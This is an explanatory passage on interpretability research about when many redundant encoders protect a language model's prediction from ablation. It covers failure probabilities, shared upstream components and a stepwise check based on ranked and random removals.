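Adding encoders does not by itself increase the share that can be removed without changing the prediction. If all the encoders contribute equally and removing some has no other effect, a prediction whose margin is 30 percent of its total support stays the same as long as fewer than 30 percent of its encoders are removed, whether it has ten or a thousand.

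Having many encoders helps protect a prediction when they fail independently. If each of $n$ encoders fails with probability $q$, the share of encoders lost is $q$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$. As $n$ grows, the actual share is more likely to be close to $q$. The table shows how often a prediction flips if its margin is 30 percent of its support.

| Chance that each encoder fails | Flips with 4 encoders | Flips with 50 encoders |
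|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | Less than 0.01% |
| 40% | 52% | 95% |

Fifty encoders protect the prediction almost perfectly when the failure rate is 10 percent. At 40 percent, adding encoders makes the prediction more likely to flip, because there is less chance that an unusually small share of them will fail.

This protection disappears if the encoders all depend on the same upstream component. If that component fails 10 percent of the time, the prediction flips at least 10 percent of the time, however many encoders there are.

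The protection also weakens if one of the fifty encoders supplies more than the whole margin. Removing one encoder at random has only a one-in-fifty chance of hitting it, but removing encoders in order of contribution, largest first, would start with it.

Redundancy protects a prediction when the joint contribution of the removed components, minus any repair, is smaller than the margin. This condition is sufficient once every term in it has been measured. Two other conditions help to judge in advance whether it will hold. The encoders must not depend on a shared upstream component that the removal disables, and the removal must not concentrate on the largest contributors unless the margin is large enough to withstand their loss.

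*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) found a similar limit in a simplified mathematical model of attention. With $H$ heads and $F$ hidden features to detect, the model could lose about $H - F$ heads without a significant drop in performance, leaving roughly one head per feature. Surplus heads did protect the model, but the experiment removed heads greedily and rescaled the output to keep its strength constant, and both choices help preserve performance. If sixteen heads were divided evenly among four features, the model could lose twelve in the best order, but losing the four that detect the same feature would leave that feature with no head.

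### A check for someone who has found many encoders

A researcher who has found fifty components that encode a token can test whether they protect the prediction as follows.

1. **Measure the margin.** Record the lead over the strongest rival and each encoder's contribution to that lead. If the encoders together contribute less than the margin, addition alone predicts that the answer will survive losing all of them.
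2. **Remove the encoders in ranked groups.** Start with the largest contributor, then remove the top two, four, eight and so on, and rerun the model each time. Continue after the first flip, because a larger removal sometimes restores the answer.
3. **Remove random groups of the same sizes.** Draw some from the whole network, to see whether the encoders matter more than other components. Draw others from among the encoders, to see whether the prediction tolerates losing typical ones. Both kinds should match the ranked groups in component type and, where possible, in layer.
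4. **Vary the replacement value.** Repeat the removals with zeros, means and resampled outputs. If the answer survives under only one of them, report which one.
5. **Report flips and margin loss together.** Give both for every group size, along with the spread across predictions. The difference between the measured loss of margin and the sum of the removed contributions shows how much the other components repaired or worsened the damage, provided the divisor is held fixed.

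Suppose the margin is 3. Removing the eight strongest encoders reduces it by 3.4 and changes the answer, while removing eight random encoders reduces it by about 0.9 and leaves the answer unchanged. The prediction therefore tolerates the loss of eight random encoders, but not the loss of its eight strongest.

A comparison with random removals should also report the size of the effect, because the spread among random groups can differ greatly between tests. Xu removed two groups of heads from OLMo 1B, testing each on a different kind of text, and compared each with five random groups. Removing one group raised the loss by 1.44 nats, which was 36 standard deviations above its controls. Removing the other raised the loss by 1.85 nats, but this was only 1.8 standard deviations above its controls, because those varied much more.

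Removing only the encoders can miss an earlier component that feeds many of them. To claim that a prediction is robust to more than the tested removals, a researcher should also trace the inputs of the largest encoders and remove any earlier component they share.
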